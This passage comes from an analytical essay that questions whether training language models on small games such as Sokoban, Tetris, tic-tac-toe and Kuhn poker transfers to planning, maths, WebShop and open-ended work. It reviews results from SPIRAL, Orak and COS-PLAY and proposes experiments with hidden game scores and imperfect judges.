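Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on very small versions of two games. The Sokoban boards were 6 × 6 with a single box, and the model had ten actions to solve each one. Tetris used a 4 × 4 board with pieces two squares long that the model could not rotate. These are the success rates on tasks outside the two games:

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
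|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, described in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocksworld, shown as a list | 17.9% | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a grid | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The harness described the same puzzles as a list, as a grid or in sentences, and Sokoban training helped only with the list and the grid. If the training had taught planning in general, we would expect some improvement with the sentences too. The model may mostly have become better at reading compact descriptions of positions.

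The 12-point WebShop gain, which looks like the best evidence that training on a game can help with practical tasks, depends heavily on the prompt. In the tests above, the model had to write out its thoughts before acting. When Hu and colleagues removed this requirement, the untrained model's success rate rose from 7.0% to 37.9%, a much larger gain than training had produced. A model trained and tested without written thoughts reached 43.8%. That is 5.9 points better than the untrained model, but with 256 test tasks the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points.

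In a conference presentation, Hu and colleagues ask whether their model had learned only the format. They point out that it beat the untrained model on grid Blocksworld under either prompt. The trained model reached 29.5%, while the best untrained score was 12.8%. This is a fair defence of the Blocksworld result, but it doesn't defend the WebShop result.

They also trained one model on the school maths problems alone and another on an equal mixture of Sokoban and maths. Sokoban training improved Sokoban and similar puzzles, while maths training improved maths but helped little with the games. The mixture helped with both, but less than specialized training did. We would expect these results if most of the learning is specific to the kind of task.

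*Orak* trained two small Llama models to imitate larger ones, using about 11,000 examples of the larger models playing 12 video games. To test transfer to unseen games, the researchers trained on ten of the games and held back Super Mario and 2048. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.1% to 3.1% of the way to the 2048 tile. Its Super Mario score rose from 31.8% to 34.4%, a gain much smaller than the variation between runs.

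After training on all 12 games, the 3-billion-parameter model improved on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, and its WebShop score rose from zero to 8.4% on easy tasks and 12.6% on hard ones. A 1-billion-parameter model got worse at WebShop after the same training, falling from 2.7% to 0.5% on easy tasks and from 1.9% to zero on hard ones.

The models were trained to copy answers from stronger ones such as GPT-4o, so these results don't show that playing games taught them anything. The examples included written reflections and plans as well as moves, so a model could have learned a useful way of writing that had little to do with games. On new levels of the training games, *Orak* attributes most of the improvement to producing valid actions more reliably. A similar change could explain why the WebShop score rose from zero. Comparing these models with ones trained on the same amount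 of text from GPT-4o's records of office tasks would show how much the games contributed.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains in mathematics and science. They had language models play tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The same model played both sides, so its opponent improved as it did. The only reward came at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

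Self-play causes a problem for credit assignment because one side may have an advantage. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so a win from that position is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each game $G$ and each side $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

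The advantage $A_{G,p}$ is the reward minus this average, and $\alpha$ determines how slowly the average changes. If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

This table shows average scores across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The middle column is for models trained to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games.

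| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10.5 points all came from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A base model may have the ability to solve a problem but fail to work through it or present its answer properly, and training on almost any task could help with that.

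The game results support this interpretation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its games on average and the self-play model won 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6%. The base model won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which depends largely on luck, so it was probably failing to give legal moves rather than choosing bad ones.

However, practice at the answer format can't fully explain SPIRAL's gains. Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents, which gave them the same kind of practice, but these models improved less on the reasoning tests. One went from winning no games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. Training against a random opponent failed altogether. An opponent that keeps improving seems to make the model reason more carefully.

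Liu and colleagues think that the models carry habits of reasoning from the games into mathematics. One such habit is case-by-case analysis, as when a poker player holding the lowest card compares folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions, and found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions late in training. The similar rates are some evidence of transfer, but many maths problems call for separate cases anyway. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

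The smallest gain, 1.4 points for the DeepSeek model, is also uncertain. In their presentation, Hu and colleagues note that SPIRAL's starting scores for this model on two mathematics tests were well below those DeepSeek had published. If the starting scores were too low, some or all of the gain may not be real.

After training COS-PLAY's model on games, Wu and colleagues tested it on Math-500 and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Its score fell slightly on both, from 46.40% to 44.60% on Math-500 and from 61.99% to 61.15% on MMLU-Pro. The Math-500 drop is only nine problems out of 500, well within chance. Wu and colleagues ran these tests to check that training had not damaged the model's general abilities, and it apparently hadn't. But the results also give no sign that learning to play these games with a skill bank improved the model's reasoning.

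None of these experiments tests whether long-horizon ability carries over. The Sokoban model had ten actions per puzzle, and a game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves. The mathematics tests require an answer to a single question, and WebShop allowed at most 30 actions. An experimenter could test this by training an agent on games with hundreds of dependent steps, then evaluating it on projects of similar length. A control agent would need the same amount of training on short games.

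### Do the same methods win?

The third claim matters most to people who develop agents, because they have to choose a method. *Orak*'s results show that the best method can change between games. *Orak* tested GPT-4o when it reflected on its last action, planned its next subtask, did both and did neither. The scores are percentages of the maximum in a courtroom game, a farming game and a detective game.

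| Method | Ace Attorney | Stardew Valley | Her Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.9 | 34.5 | 64.2 |
| Reflection | 85.3 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| Planning | 52.7 | 54.9 | 59.4 |
| Both | 52.8 | 81.4 | 62.0 |

Reflection was the best method in Ace Attorney and the worst in Stardew Valley, while in Her Story the choice of method made little difference. Using both methods had the best average rank across all 12 games, but a developer who had tested only Ace Attorney would have chosen reflection alone. Because the ranking changes this much between games, we can't assume it will hold for office work.

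Some rankings are more stable across environments. GiGPO beat GRPO in Sokoban, in a text game of household chores and in a simulated shop. But all three have automatic scores and recurring states, and can be restarted at will. GiGPO depends on all of these features, so we can't infer from these results how it would do without them.

Skill libraries helped in Minecraft, but this result did not carry over to mathematics. When Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi repeated the Voyager experiment in Minecraft, the library cut the average number of rounds needed to make an iron pickaxe from 30.4 to 16.2. The two mathematics systems that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined hardly ever reused the skills in their libraries, probably because subgoals seldom recur in competition problems as they do in Minecraft.

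Wu and colleagues describe COS-PLAY as adaptable across domains because it needed at most 25 rounds of training in each game. But they trained it separately for each game, so their results show that developers can apply the same training method to several games, not that a skill learned in one helps in another. They leave the transfer of skills between domains to future work.

### What a test on open-ended work would need

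None of the experiments above tested open-ended work. The maths and science tests have known answers, and WebShop scores purchases automatically. So even the clearest gains come from tasks that a program can check, as it can check a game.

Reinforcement learning needs rewards, and developers can produce them easily only where results are easy to check. Models may therefore improve faster in games than on work that people have to judge, and rising game scores would then overstate progress on that work.

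An experimenter could test this by giving twenty or thirty models the same open-ended tasks, such as planning an exhibition, and having experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If game scores still predicted the grades after controlling for general ability, that would support the first claim. Repeating the tasks with several generations of models would show whether models were improving more slowly at these tasks than at games.

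Open-ended work may still differ from a game even when it can be scored automatically. Museum visitors are easy to count, but nobody can list all the ways to attract more, so an agent given that goal still has to think of something worth trying.

### What a testbed can show without predicting job performance

Defenders of games as testbeds can accept all of this. Wu and colleagues describe games as a "controlled setting" for studying how a player and its skill bank develop together, which is a more modest aim than predicting how well an agent would do a job. To learn why skill banks help, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time, which is very hard in a real company.

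I find this reply convincing for claims about mechanisms. For example, the claim that skill banks help when subgoals recur often enough to justify the work of building them fits the results in both Minecraft, where skill banks helped, and mathematics, where they didn't. The broader claim that skill banks help agents fits only the Minecraft result. Games are a good place to test the narrower claim because the experimenter controls how often subgoals recur. Someone who wants to use a skill bank for office work can first count how often subgoals recur in that work.

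The reply is weaker when a method needs something that only the game supplies. An experiment may correctly show that COS-PLAY's contracts improve play when the score is accurate, but we can't infer from it what happens when a judge accepts bad plans. Researchers can study such conditions by removing a game's advantages one at a time.

Some existing benchmarks are closer to open-ended work than Candy Crush is, but still let the experimenter check what the agent achieved. Agents aren't told which objectives count in EBR-bench or how the rules work in ARC-AGI-3. The worlds in *AgentOdyssey* never reset, and SciCrafter sets discovery tasks in Minecraft.

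The automatic score would be an especially useful feature to remove, because the experimenter can hide it from the agent and still use it. In a crafting game, the experimenter could tell the agent to prepare a village for winter without listing what that requires. A judging model would decide which attempts had succeeded and which skills should enter the bank, while the game kept a hidden record of whether the villagers had enough food, fuel and shelter.

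The experimenter could then count the bad skills the judge had let in and deliberately vary the judge's accuracy. Running the agent with and without its skill bank at each level of accuracy would show how many mistakes the judge can make before the bank does more harm than good. A company considering the system could check its own judge against a small sample of work graded by experts to see whether it was accurate enough.
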